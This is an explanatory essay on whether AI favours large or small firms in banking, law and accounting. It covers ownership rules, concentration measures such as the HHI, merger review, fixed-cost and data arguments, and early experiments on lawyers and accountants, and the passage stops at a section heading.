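# Does AI Concentrate Banking, Law and Accounting Around the Largest Firms?

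## How banking, law and accounting are organised, and how concentration is measured

Banks, law firms and accounting firms buy or build artificial intelligence (AI) to serve their clients, but it is unclear whether AI will let the largest firms take business from smaller competitors. It could favour large firms, because they can spread the cost of an expensive system over more work, or small firms, because they can now rent abilities that once required a large staff. The gains could also go to AI companies, investors and clients, leaving the ranking of the professional firms much the same.

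Competition specialists treat banking, law and accounting as downstream industries, which use AI to produce something else rather than making AI models, chips or cloud services. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for competition authorities by Ania Thiemann, examines whether AI makes it easier for new firms to enter a market or strengthens established ones, and finds that the answer depends heavily on context. In these professions much of that context is legal, because the law decides who may do the work and who may own the firms that do it.

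### Banks: charters and deposits

A bank takes deposits, which it owes back to its customers on demand or at short notice, and lends most of the money out at a higher rate. It needs a charter, the licence to operate as a bank, which in the United States either the federal government or a state can grant. Which agency supervises a bank depends on its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, as well as the holding companies that own most banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, supervises the remaining state banks, called "nonmember" banks.

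The agency that will regulate the bank resulting from a merger normally decides whether to approve the merger. *FDIC Proposes Revised Approach to Review of Bank Mergers*, from the newsletter bankregblog, illustrates this with Capital One's purchase of Discover. Discover was a nonmember bank supervised by the FDIC, but Capital One has a national charter, so the decision fell to the OCC, and the Federal Reserve had to separately approve the merger of the holding companies. Only four of the 33 insured institutions with at least $100 billion in assets at the end of 2023 were nonmember banks, so the FDIC's merger policy mainly affects smaller banks.

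A bank's charter also affects which state laws it must follow. National banks are exempt from certain state laws, an exemption known as "preemption". In September 2026 the FDIC proposed extending preemption to some of the business that state-chartered banks do outside their home state (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks*).

Investors can buy shares in a bank's holding company on the stock market, although anyone who wants control needs regulators' approval, and US law keeps most commercial companies from controlling a bank. A large bank can therefore pay for technology with outside shareholders' money, which most law firms cannot do.

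### Law firms: partnerships and Rule 5.4

Most large law firms are partnerships. The senior lawyers own the firm, supply its capital and divide its profit. In the United States a rule of professional conduct all but requires lawyers to be the owners. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' body, publishes Model Rules that bind nobody directly but serve as the blueprint for state rules, as the Institute for Legal Reform's *Selling Out* (2023), a report against outside investment in law firms, explains. Under Model Rule 5.4, which Quimbee's *Model Rule of Professional Conduct 5.4* summarises, a lawyer may not:

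- share legal fees with a non-lawyer;
- form a partnership with a non-lawyer if any of its business is the practice of law;
- let someone who recommends or pays the lawyer direct the lawyer's professional judgment;
- practise in a for-profit corporation if a non-lawyer owns any part of it, is an officer of it or can control the lawyers' judgment.

Defenders of the rule say it protects clients, because an investor who needs a quick return might press lawyers to settle a case early or to sell a client work it does not need. Critics answer that outside money could pay for cheaper ways of delivering legal help to people who now go without it. A firm that cannot sell shares must pay for AI systems from the partners' profits or with borrowed money. A partner two years from retirement, who will have no shares to sell on leaving, gains little from an investment that takes ten years to pay off.

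The ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms has gaps. Arizona abolished its ban and now licenses "alternative business structures", law firms that non-lawyers may own. Utah allows them too. Non-lawyer ownership in the District of Columbia dates to 1991, according to the D.C. Bar. The American Bar Association has concluded that a lawyer from a state that bans such firms may invest passively in one where they are legal, according to HWG's *How ABA Opinion Shifts Alternative Biz Structure Landscape* (2022). Litigation funders such as Burford Capital are pitching a way around the ban, in which investors own a separate company that runs a firm's back office while the lawyers keep the legal practice.

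The United Kingdom went much further. For more than a decade it has had almost no restrictions on outside investment in law firms or on partnerships between lawyers and other professionals, according to *The scrambled competitive map* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026), an essay from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession. In 2026 the US software company Carta used this freedom to buy a regulated British law firm. All four of the largest accounting networks are licensed to practise law in the UK, and KPMG has become the first of them to be licensed in the United States, through Arizona's programme. Roberts and Wilkins nonetheless judged that the opening has had little effect on the position of the top law firms. That is some evidence that reputation and client relationships protect those firms more than the ownership rule does. It is weaker evidence about the future, because for most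 of that decade law firms had little reason to raise large sums for technology.

### Accounting firms: the audit licence and the networks

Accounting firms sell audits, tax work and consulting, but the law reserves only audits for them. An audit is an independent check of an organisation's accounts. In the United States, only a firm licensed by a state board may sign one, and certified public accountants must own a majority of that firm. A firm that audits companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Most consulting and much tax preparation needs no comparable licence, so private equity investors have split firms in two. The accountants keep the audit practice, and the investors buy into a separate company that does everything else. Some investors build a large firm this way by buying many small ones, which is called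 a roll-up. Roberts and Wilkins trace one roll-up to 2024, when investors began to combine the member firms of Grant Thornton, a network just below the four largest.

Auditors must also be independent of the companies they audit. They may not own shares in a client or sell it services whose results they would then have to check, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial systems. These rules leave a client with fewer choices than a count of firms suggests. For example, a multinational may consider only the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) able to audit it. If one of them built its finance system and another runs its internal audit, only two can do the external audit, and one of those is probably the present auditor.

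Each of the Big Four is a global network of national firms that share a name, methods and technology. The partners in each country own their own firm and answer to their own regulator. A network can spread the cost of an AI system across a hundred or more countries if the national partnerships agree to pay for it.

### The four-firm share and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. The simplest measure is the four-firm share, the combined market share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) covers every firm by adding up the squares of their percentage shares. A single-firm market scores 10,000, five equal firms score 2,000, six score 1,667, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight.

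The two measures can disagree about the same market. Take an invented one at two dates:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest firms | 30% each | 25% each |
| Next two firms | 10% each | 18% each |
| Small firms | twenty with 1% each | fourteen with 1% each |
| Number of firms | 24 | 18 |
| Four-firm share | 80% | 86% |
| HHI | 2,020 | 1,912 |

At the earlier date the two leaders contribute 1,800 points to the HHI, the next two firms 200 and the twenty small firms 20. At the later date the leaders contribute 1,250, the next two 648 and the small firms 14. The HHI falls by 108 points because the two leaders have lost share to the next two, and squaring gives that loss great weight. Over the same period the four-firm share rises by six percentage points. A quarter of the firms also disappear, but this lowers the HHI by only six points out of more than 2,000.

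The better measure depends on whose position is at issue. A large client that only the top four firms can serve now chooses among four bidders that are more evenly matched, and may well get a better price. The owners of the six vanished firms, and clients who preferred a small firm, have lost out. In this example, the four-firm share and the number of firms show that large firms are taking business from small ones, while the HHI moves in the wrong direction.

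The HHI still matters because merger reviewers rely on it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) jointly wrote the current US merger guidelines in 2023, and the FTC has since confirmed that they remain in effect. Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, as the invented market is at both dates. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either the market ends up above 1,800 or the merged firm holds over 30% of it. The firms can rebut the presumption with evidence. A merger of firms with shares of *a* and *b* percent adds 2*ab* points to the HHI, so a merger of two firms with 10% each adds 200.

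Small purchases can pass under that formula. In the market above, a leader with 30% that buys a 1% firm adds only 60 points. It could buy all twenty small firms separately and reach 50% without adding more than 98 points in any one deal, although the HHI would have climbed from 2,020 to 3,600. Another of the 2023 guidelines allows the agencies to examine a series of purchases, such as a roll-up, as a whole. But merger review does not cover a firm that grows by winning clients, and AI could well raise concentration in that way.

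Bank mergers face two versions of the test. The Justice Department has withdrawn from the separate 1995 bank merger guidelines and applies the general 2023 guidelines, while the FDIC has restored an older policy. Under its *Statement of Policy on Bank Merger Transactions* (2025), the FDIC will normally not block a merger on competition grounds if the HHI ends at 1,800 or below or rises by less than 200 points, unless the Justice Department objects. If a bank with 15% of a highly concentrated local market buys one with 5%, the HHI rises by 150 points, so the merger passes the FDIC's screen but fails the Justice Department's.

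### Size, concentration and market power

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above its cost without losing most of its customers. Economists often measure it by the markup, the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. A firm that charges $1,000 for a contract review that costs it $800 in extra labour has a markup of 1.25.

Size, concentration and market power often rise together, but they don't have to. If a firm doubles its revenue while its market also doubles, its share stays the same. Concentration can rise because an efficient firm cuts its fees and wins clients, who then pay less. Prices may stay low even in a highly concentrated market if new firms can enter easily, so the FDIC considers whether an online bank might start advertising in a town before it decides on a merger there. A law firm with a tiny share of the national market can still have considerable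 power over a client it has served for twenty years, because a new firm would have to learn the client's affairs from the beginning.

AI also makes the markup harder to interpret. Suppose the firm above does 1,000 contract reviews a year and installs a system that halves the labour cost of each to $400. The system has a fixed cost of $400,000 a year, which does not grow with the amount of work. The firm's profit is still $200,000, but its markup has doubled to 2.5. Judged by its markup alone, the firm would appear to have gained market power, when it has only replaced some of its labour costs with a fixed cost.

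### Which market to measure

Whether concentration rises or falls can depend on how the market is defined. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have two local banks that split the deposits evenly. Each town has an HHI of 5,000, but the country, with twenty banks at 5% each, has an HHI of only 500. A national bank then opens in every town and wins a third of the deposits, drawing equally on the two local banks. The HHI in each town falls to 3,333 because depositors now have three banks to choose from, while the national HHI rises to 1,333.

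Bank regulators look mainly at local concentration. The FDIC starts with counties or metropolitan areas and uses each bank's share of deposits there to approximate its share of banking business. Local measures are needed because national ones can miss large changes in rural areas. Richardson, Mitchell and Flynn (2026), in *Without a Comment Period, FDIC's Rapid Review Track for De Minimis Mergers*, counted 530 FDIC-supervised banks with $133.9 million or less in assets, whose purchase the agency could approve without public comment under a September 2026 proposal. Together these banks hold at most about $71 billion, well under 1% of US bank assets, so their disappearance would barely change a national measure. Yet if their buyers closed every branch, 112 counties would lose at least 30% of their bank branches and 11 would lose them all. Richardson and colleagues, who work for an advocacy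 group critical of the proposal, present this as a measure of exposure, not a forecast.

Reviewers must also decide who counts as a competitor. The Justice Department's HHI excludes credit unions, which are cooperatives that offer much the same accounts as banks. Other federal regulators may include them but rarely count their deposits in full, according to S&P Global's *Regulators rarely give credit unions full-weighting in bank M&A reviews* (2026). In a town with four equal banks and a credit union of the same size, the HHI is 2,500 without the credit union, 2,000 with it and about 2,100 if its deposits count for half. ABA Banking Journal (2025), a bankers' trade magazine, argued that the 1995 tests had fallen behind the growth of online banks and nonbank lenders. Its publisher represents banks that would like to merge more easily, but its point about measurement holds because local deposit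 shares miss customers who have moved to an app.

The most important divisions in law and accounting are between segments, the kinds of work and client within a profession. Roberts and Wilkins put the legal market at nearly a trillion dollars, with no firm holding much more than 1% of it, which implies an HHI of roughly 100 at most. But a company fighting a hostile takeover chooses from a short list of firms with the right experience. Similarly, thousands of accounting firms can keep a restaurant's books, but very few can audit a bank with offices in sixty countries. A profession can look fragmented as a whole while a handful of firms divide its most profitable work, and AI could raise concentration at one level while lowering it at the other. Concentration measures at both levels leave out work that clients do themselves. Companies have long spent about 60% of their legal budgets on outside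 providers, according to Roberts and Wilkins, so if AI helps their own lawyers do more, every law firm could lose business without any change in the firms' shares.

### Firms that publish no accounts

Listed banks report revenue, costs and profit every quarter, but most US law firms and the US member firms of the Big Four are private partnerships that do not have to publish accounts. Trade publications such as *The American Lawyer* rank law firms by revenue, using figures that the firms supply or reporters estimate. The Big Four announce their global revenue but not their profit. More information is available in Britain, where limited liability partnerships must file accounts at a public registry.

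Gaps in the data on small firms have little effect on the HHI. In the invented market, the twenty small firms together add only 20 points. The leaders' revenue within a particular segment and the segment's total size matter more, but few firms disclose them. When these figures are missing, the Justice Department allows a cruder method, counting the significant competitors.

Market power is even harder to detect in a partnership, because the partners are both its workers and its owners. Take a firm with 40 partners, revenue of $100 million and costs of $60 million. Its accounting profit is $40 million, or $1 million per partner. If each partner could earn $800,000 as an employee elsewhere, $32 million of that profit is really pay and the surplus is $8 million. At $900,000 the surplus halves to $4 million, and published figures are not enough to determine which salary is right.

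## The case that AI favours the largest firms

Those who expect AI to concentrate banking, law and accounting argue that the largest firms can better afford the technology and have more client data, more skilled staff, stronger reputations and more power to buy rivals. Much of this argument depends on whether firms build their own AI systems or rent models from AI suppliers, because renting removes some advantages of size but not others.

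### Fixed costs

Suppose an AI system costs F a year however much work the firm does, and saves the firm a share s of its revenue. The system pays for itself if the firm's revenue is above F/s. If F is $100 million and s is 5%, the break-even revenue is $2 billion. The 5% is an assumption, but the cost is realistic for the top law firms. Kirkland & Ellis expects to spend more than $100 million on custom AI in 2026, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw's AI Arms Race Just Escalated*.

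| Revenue | Yearly saving | Saving minus cost | As a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $25 million | −$75 million | −15% |
| $2 billion | $100 million | 0 | 0% |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $400 million | 4% |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $900 million | 4.5% |

The $10 billion firm could cut its fees by 4% and earn as much as before, which the $500 million firm could not match. Size matters less among the largest firms, since doubling revenue from $10 billion to $20 billion would allow a further cut of only half a percentage point. A fixed cost of this kind would therefore widen the gap between firms that can afford the system and those that cannot more than the gaps among the very largest firms. Economists also use fixed costs to explain superstar firms, highly productive firms that take a growing share of their industry's sales with relatively few workers.

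*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) builds such a threshold into a model of the whole economy. As AI becomes cheaper in the model, the firms that already use it, most of them large, use more of it and gain market share. At the same time, smaller firms cross the threshold and win some of that share back. The first effect is larger while few firms use AI, so concentration rises until about 15% of firms have adopted it and then falls. About 18% of US businesses already use AI, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall from here. But 18% is only slightly past the peak, and their calibrated model reproduces an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at it. The model also describes the economy as a whole, so concentration could still be rising in a profession where a useful system costs more than average.

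The cost of adopting AI may also rise with a firm's size, but large firms can still keep an advantage. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of US banks, models this cost as c₀ + c₁S^φ + c₂ × complexity, where S is the bank's size. Only c₀, which covers items such as software licences, is the same for every bank. Large banks run many old systems, some inherited from banks they bought, and must reconcile the data in all of them before AI can work across the whole organisation. If the extra cost is a constant share of revenue, say 2%, the net saving rate falls from 5% to 3% and the threshold rises to $3.3 billion, which still favours large firms. The largest lose their advantage only if φ is above 1, meaning that the cost grows faster than the bank does.

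Renting a model weakens the premise further. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) explains that an outside developer then bears the fixed cost of training and charges by the query or by the token, a small unit of text. Suppose a firm pays usage fees equal to 1% of its revenue and spends $200,000 a year on set-up and supervision. If the rented model also saves 5% of revenue, the threshold at which it covers its costs is $200,000 divided by 4%, or $5 million in revenue instead of $2 billion.

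Building would then make sense only for a firm whose gains from its own system cover the $100 million. If the only gain is the 1% of revenue saved in rental fees, the firm needs revenue of about $10 billion, roughly Kirkland's size. If its own system also saves 4% of revenue more than the rented one, $2 billion is enough. The fixed-cost premise therefore depends on how much better a private system works than one that anybody can rent.

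Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, describe the same choice between paying the high fixed costs of in-house systems and waiting until general-purpose models are accurate enough. Using companies' annual reports up to 2025, they found that adoption rises with headcount among technology companies but not among others. Since every company in the S&P 500 is large, the finding compares large firms with very large ones and doesn't show whether small firms fall below a size threshold for adoption. The biggest companies are the first to adopt even rented AI, although larger customers of ChatGPT Enterprise use it less per employee, according to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026).

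### Client data

A private system could work much better than a rented one if it were trained on records that no other firm has. A firm with more clients would collect more records, use them to build better tools and so attract still more clients.

*Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019) models this "data feedback loop". Each firm has to guess the best way to produce, which keeps changing, and worse guesses lower the quality of its product. Production generates data that improve the next guess. A productive firm invests more, grows and collects more data. It also produces more than it otherwise would, because the extra output yields extra data.

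In the same model, diminishing returns to data limit the advantage of size. Each record adds the same amount of precision, but the expected squared error is the inverse of precision, so each record reduces it by less than the one before. Suppose a firm with no records has an expected squared error of 1, and each record carries as much information as the firm had at the start. The first nine records reduce the error by 0.9, to 0.1, and the next ninety reduce it by only 0.09, to 0.01.

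When Farboodi and colleagues simulated the model, the very largest firms grew substantially larger, although most of the parameters were round numbers chosen for illustration. In a second simulation, small entrants that collected more data from each sale lost money at first and then overtook the established firms. They did so sooner when conditions changed quickly, because old data lost its value. *Data Economy and Market Concentration in a Model of Firm Dynamics* (Konishi, 2026) puts a later version of the theory into a standard model of firms entering and leaving an industry. In this model, concentration rises as firms get better at using data, until diminishing returns set in and the top firms lose their advantage.

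A larger market share need not mean higher prices either. In a model by the economists Eeckhout and Veldkamp, a firm with a lot of data invests in producing at a larger scale and a lower marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Data also change the firm's risk and the mix of goods it makes, so markups can change differently for a product, a firm and an industry.

Whether the loop operates in the professions depends on the kind of record and on who may use it. A bank's transaction records fit the theory best because they are numerous and uniform, and they show whether a borrower repaid or a payment was fraudulent. But for ordinary consumer lending, a bank that already has records of a million loans may gain little from a million more.

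An auditor sees its clients' complete ledgers, and a network with thousands of clients could learn what an unusual entry looks like in each industry. But the ledgers belong to the clients, and an accountant may not disclose one client's confidential information to another. Lawyers owe a similar duty. A model trained on client files could reproduce parts of them in another client's matter, so a firm needs the client's consent, reliable anonymisation or a system that keeps the files apart. Keeping them apart also stops the tool from learning across clients, and the loop depends on that learning. Firooz and colleagues make a similar judgement about companies in general. In their main calibration, a firm's own data add nothing to its AI, partly because firms are reluctant to hand the data over. When they let a firm's own data improve its AI, concentration still rises and then falls.

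Law firms nonetheless treat their own experience as an asset. In Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age*, Nicole Bradick of the legal services company Factor argues that only a firm's ability to extract and use its people's knowledge will set it apart. Fried Frank is building tools on data it has long kept well organised. Kirkland's CTRAN database, which shows trends in the terms of past mergers, gave it an advantage that rivals could not easily copy, according to Legal IT Insider's *Kirkland & Ellis has form for building its own technology*. These examples are more persuasive for rare work than for routine work. A firm that has handled two hundred hostile takeovers knows things that a firm with five does not, and neither has enough cases for diminishing returns to set in. For an ordinary lease, a few hundred precedents are probably as useful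 as fifty thousand.

A smaller firm can also use its own records without training a model. Thomson Reuters, which sells technology to law firms, suggests organising closed matters, briefs and standard clauses into a searchable collection. A retrieval system then finds the relevant documents and passes them to a rented model along with the lawyer's question.

Trade in data could erode the advantage further. *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) surveys competition in the supply of AI and concludes that market power there will depend heavily on whether firms can trade data with one another. Many firms can use the same data, so the obstacle is the owner's unwillingness to sell. Gans argues that firms hold back training data because they fear that a buyer will displace them. For the data a system needs to make each prediction, research on information sharing suggests that firms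 share less as their market power grows, unless they have committed to sharing in advance.

Gans writes about AI suppliers, but the reasoning also applies to the professions, with different results in each. Consumer lending already has a data market in the credit bureaus, which pool repayment records from many lenders and sell reports to small and large banks. The merger agreements of US listed companies are largely public, so a rival can assemble part of a deal database, though not the terms of private deals or the reasoning behind them. An audit firm cannot sell its clients' ledgers. Confidentiality therefore limits what a large firm can learn from its clients and also prevents the trade that would let a small firm catch up.

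Renting AI models only partly weakens the data premise. Everyone who rents a model benefits from the public and licensed text its developer trained it on. Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, found that improvements in computing power favour data-rich firms, while access to data that others have already processed reduces concentration. A rented model gives customers access to such processed data, but they still have to supply their own private records.

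### AI staff and computing capacity

A private system needs people who can build and maintain it. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to track workers who left AI jobs for other companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top 10% of hiring firms took 73.0% of these workers in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. The paper's estimate for the United States implies that a firm with twice as many past AI hires as another attracts slightly more than twice as many new ones. Seven of the ten most central firms in the US hiring network in 2022 were technology companies, but JPMorgan Chase was also in the top ten.

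The firms at the top change more often than the concentration suggests. On average, 72.6% of the firms at the core of the US network for AI workers were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. AI hiring also remained less concentrated than other hiring, where the top tenth of firms made about 83% of hires. More AI workers moved from finance into technology than the pattern of other job moves would predict, so large banks may have outcompeted small banks for these workers and then lost them to Amazon or Alphabet. The records stop in 2022, before most of the spending on generative AI. Law firms have a further disadvantage in hiring AI workers, because in most US states they cannot offer an engineer a partnership.

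Renting shifts much of this hiring to the supplier, but a firm still needs staff who can fit a model to its work and judge the results. Firooz and colleagues assume that workers with AI skills account for 70% of the cost of using AI and the model itself for only 30%. If that split is roughly right for professional firms, cheap models would still leave them with most of the difficulty of hiring people with AI skills.

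The evidence on computing capacity is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a company with its own cloud platform can reserve scarce processors and spread their cost over many services. Banks, law firms and accounting networks do not own such platforms. A large bank could secure similar access with a long contract, and it can probably negotiate lower usage fees than a small bank, but a discount is a much smaller advantage than having AI that its rivals lack.

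### Reputation and liability

Clients of these professions also pay for the assurance that somebody reliable stands behind the work. Suppose a serious legal mistake in an acquisition would cost a company $50 million, and a leading law firm charges $200,000 for the work while a small one charges $50,000. The leading firm is worth the extra $150,000 if it lowers the chance of the mistake by at least 0.3 percentage points. If AI halves both fees, the gap shrinks to $75,000, and a reduction of 0.15 points is enough. So as fees fall, a smaller difference in trust can lead clients to choose the leading firm.

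A firm's ability to pay for its mistakes matters, as well as its ability to avoid them. A firm that signs an audit opinion or files a brief is responsible for it, even if software produced the draft. Its insurance pays only up to a limit, and beyond that the client depends on the firm's own capital. A firm with $10 million of insurance and little capital cannot cover a $50 million loss, however capable its AI is.

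Clients have also begun to ask how firms control the technology. Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2026) reported a KPMG survey of 468 senior in-house lawyers, 82% of whom expected their outside firms to track and share their use of AI on client matters. KPMG sells legal services and has some interest in the result, but the expectation is plausible and expensive to meet. In Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Ramps Up AI Training to Combat Breach Threats, Misuses*, about 57% of surveyed firms said they had AI governance teams. Such a team is another fixed cost, even for a firm that rents its model.

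This premise is at least as strong when firms rent AI, because if every firm can use the same model, the name on the opinion is one of the few differences left between them. In the United Kingdom, a decade of outside investment hardly disturbed the leading law firms, which also supports the premise.

However, reputation better explains why the leaders keep their clients than why they would win new ones. A small business that wants its accounts prepared was not paying for a famous name before AI and has little reason to start. The leaders would win that work only if they were willing to do it at small-business prices. AI may also make trust less important, because a client that can check a contract with its own model has less need to rely on the seller's name. This is less true of audits, because lenders and investors want the auditor's signature.

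### Buying smaller rivals

Large firms have a reason to buy firms that are too small to recover the cost of building their own system. The firm with $500 million of revenue would lose $75 million a year by building the $100 million system. A larger firm that already has the system can extend it to the smaller firm's work and save $25 million a year at little extra cost. It can therefore pay the owners more than the business is worth on its own, and the owners have reason to accept because they expect rivals' fees to fall.

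Cheaper finance may add to large firms' advantage. Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2018) argue in *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* that large firms with long histories give investors more data to analyse. As computers improve, investors can forecast these firms' earnings more accurately, see less risk in their shares and supply capital more cheaply. The theory fits a listed bank, but not a partnership that sells no shares. It also treats small firms as young, whereas many community banks, the small banks that lend and take deposits mainly in their own area, have decades of records.

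A firm that can rent a model loses most of its motive to sell to a buyer that has its own system. On the earlier assumptions, the $500 million firm could rent a model and keep about $20 million a year of the saving, so the buyer's system would add only about $5 million. Smaller accounting firms can also raise money from private equity by joining a roll-up, which makes them part of a larger group but not necessarily of a market leader.

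Mergers also impose costs on the buyer, because each one adds another set of systems to connect. This raises complexity, the last term in the formula from *The Innovation Tax*. A bank that buys ten small rivals to spread the cost of its AI must move their customers' records onto its own platform before it saves any money. Large established companies often buy new AI companies, according to the OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026). A bank or law firm that did the same would acquire staff and tools without old systems to connect, and might remove a future competitor.

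## The case that AI helps smaller firms and new entrants

People who expect smaller firms to gain argue that AI lowers the minimum efficient scale of professional work, the smallest size at which a firm's average cost is about as low as its larger rivals'. Size has mattered partly because some jobs need many people at once. Suppose a company wants 1,000 hours of contract review finished in a week, before signing an acquisition. At 50 hours each, that takes 20 lawyers, so a firm of six cannot bid. If AI cuts the work by 80%, four lawyers are enough, so the smaller firm can bid.

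### Lower barriers to entry

The 2025 OECD background note describes several ways AI could help smaller firms and new entrants. Most directly, it can replace labour. A small team can use AI for compliance monitoring, customer support and data analysis, which used to need large staffs, so a new firm can start with lower fixed costs and grow in small steps. Firms can also rent individual AI components. A start-up that sells financial analysis can connect another company's model to its product so that clients can ask questions about their data in ordinary language, then reuse the same model for its own compliance work.

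The note describes new lenders in Africa that use AI to judge borrowers by their phone use and transaction histories. If these data predict repayment well, a new lender does not need decades of its own loan files, which weakens large banks' advantage from their records. But these lenders work where few people have a formal credit history. Phone data probably add less in the United States, where any bank can buy a credit report.

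AI may also help clients find small firms. A company that has used the same law firm for years may not know of an eight-lawyer specialist in another city, and an AI search tool could make such firms easy to find and compare. But the tool could also steer clients towards well-known firms if its rankings favour them.

The note acknowledges that small firms may struggle to pay for the staff training, cybersecurity and connections to old systems that adopting AI also requires, and that larger firms may capture a disproportionate share of the gains. Its examples are illustrative, and data on firms entering and leaving markets remain limited, so the note is better evidence that barriers could fall than that small firms are winning clients.

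*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) comes closer to measuring entry. It compares areas within the same city and finds that, after the release of ChatGPT, areas with high AI exposure gained about eight more new small firms per quarter than others, while fewer large firms started there. The paper attributes this to AI reducing fixed costs and substituting for scarce managers. However, it covers firms in general, and a new bank or audit firm still needs a licence. A count of new firms also doesn't measure their sales, and hundreds of one-person practices would barely change the market share of a profession's four largest firms.

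In a November 2025 submission to competition authorities, Business at OECD (BIAC), which represents employers at the organisation, argued that AI gives small companies sophisticated tools cheaply, without requiring strong technical skills or large datasets. It said it was premature to assume that AI will concentrate markets. It accepted that big firms are far ahead in adopting AI and that some industries may consolidate, but it blamed small firms' difficulties on a lack of capital, expertise and appetite for risk more than on anticompetitive conduct. That explanation suits large companies that want to avoid intervention by competition authorities. A more useful point for the professions is that followers learn from early adopters, so a small firm can let others pay for failed experiments and then rent the tools that worked.

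### What a rented tool costs a small practice

In the earlier example, a firm that rented a tool and spent $200,000 a year on set-up and supervision broke even at $5 million of revenue. A small practice might spend only $50,000 a year. If it also saved 4% of its revenue after usage fees, it would break even at $1.25 million.

| Revenue | Yearly saving after usage fees | Saving minus set-up cost | As a share of revenue |
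|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 | −6% |
| $1.25 million | $50,000 | 0 | 0% |
| $5 million | $200,000 | $150,000 | 3% |
| $50 million | $2 million | $1.95 million | 3.9% |

A $50 million firm gets almost the full 4% from the rented tool, so a rival two hundred times its size gains almost nothing extra.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions. Much of the $50,000 is likely to be the lawyers' or accountants' own time, and at $400 an hour the full amount would cover 125 hours. If the work is needed only once and the system lasts three years, the yearly cost is about $17,000 and the threshold falls to about $420,000, which some sole practitioners earn. If checking the output reduces the net saving to only 1%, the threshold rises to $5 million. The software need not cost much. Anthropic includes Claude for Legal in its ordinary subscription tiers, according to the investment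 firm Activant Capital.

In Law Bytes' *Zack Shapiro on the Claude AI Native Law Firm* (2026), Shapiro, a New York lawyer who used to practise at the large firm Davis Polk, argues that a general-purpose model is already powerful enough to transform a legal practice. His two-person practice serves more than 200 clients (More Than Lawyer's *How To Create a Claude-Native AI Law Firm with Zack Shapiro* (2026)). In Chambers' *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm*, Simon Leaf of the small British firm Three Points Law estimates that one of its lawyers can handle matters that would have needed three or four at a big firm. These are founders' accounts of their own businesses, and a client count is a poor measure of output, since 200 start-ups with two contracts a year each may need less work than one lawsuit. Still, the accounts make it plausible that very small firms can afford the technology and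 use it daily.

### Experiments on lawyers and accountants

The first experiments with generative AI mostly found that the weakest workers gained most. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave law students realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. Students with AI worked much faster, but the quality of their work rose only slightly, mainly among the least skilled. In a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, quality rose by 43% for the lower-performing half and 17% for the upper half. The OECD note draws on that trial to suggest that AI can substitute for experience and so help small firms compete.

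Later models raised quality as well as speed. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources. Each of the 127 students did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Michigan Law, 2025). Both tools improved the work, and productivity rose by between 50% and 130% in five of the six tasks. A 50% gain taken entirely as time saved would cut the time for a task by a third. In the earlier working paper, o1-preview also led to some invented material, while students using Vincent produced about as much as students without AI. A small firm that relies on a general-purpose model therefore has to allow time for checking its output.

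Four professors at the University of Minnesota ran a second trial with about 100 law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half the students used AI to turn five legal sources into a summary of a rule. Their summaries were 50% to 70% better than the others', and they finished sooner (Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*). They also did better on the next task, which everyone completed without AI. At the end, all the students had 20 minutes to revise a memo with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse, perhaps partly because time was so short. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, adds that although the gap between students narrowed, their ranking stayed the same.

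Neither trial used practising lawyers. Developers have since replaced all the models involved, so the gains from current systems are probably larger. A tool built for one job can do well even without the newest model. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a randomised trial, people who checked debt-collection cases with a custom assistant were faster and more accurate.

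The evidence on accountants is thinner and, unlike the other evidence, suggests that senior staff gain more from AI than junior staff. Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and studied the records of 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. AI users had 55% higher weekly client support, moved about 8.5% of their time away from routine data entry, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Senior accountants stepped in when the system signalled low confidence, while junior staff more often accepted doubtful entries and gained less, according to Stanford's business school, where the study appeared. Firms chose whether to use the software, so some of the difference may exist because better-run firms adopted it first. A controlled experiment with accounting professionals, registered as *The use of AI in accounting tasks*, was due to end in May 2026, but its registry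 entry gives only the design.

### Whether novices still gain most

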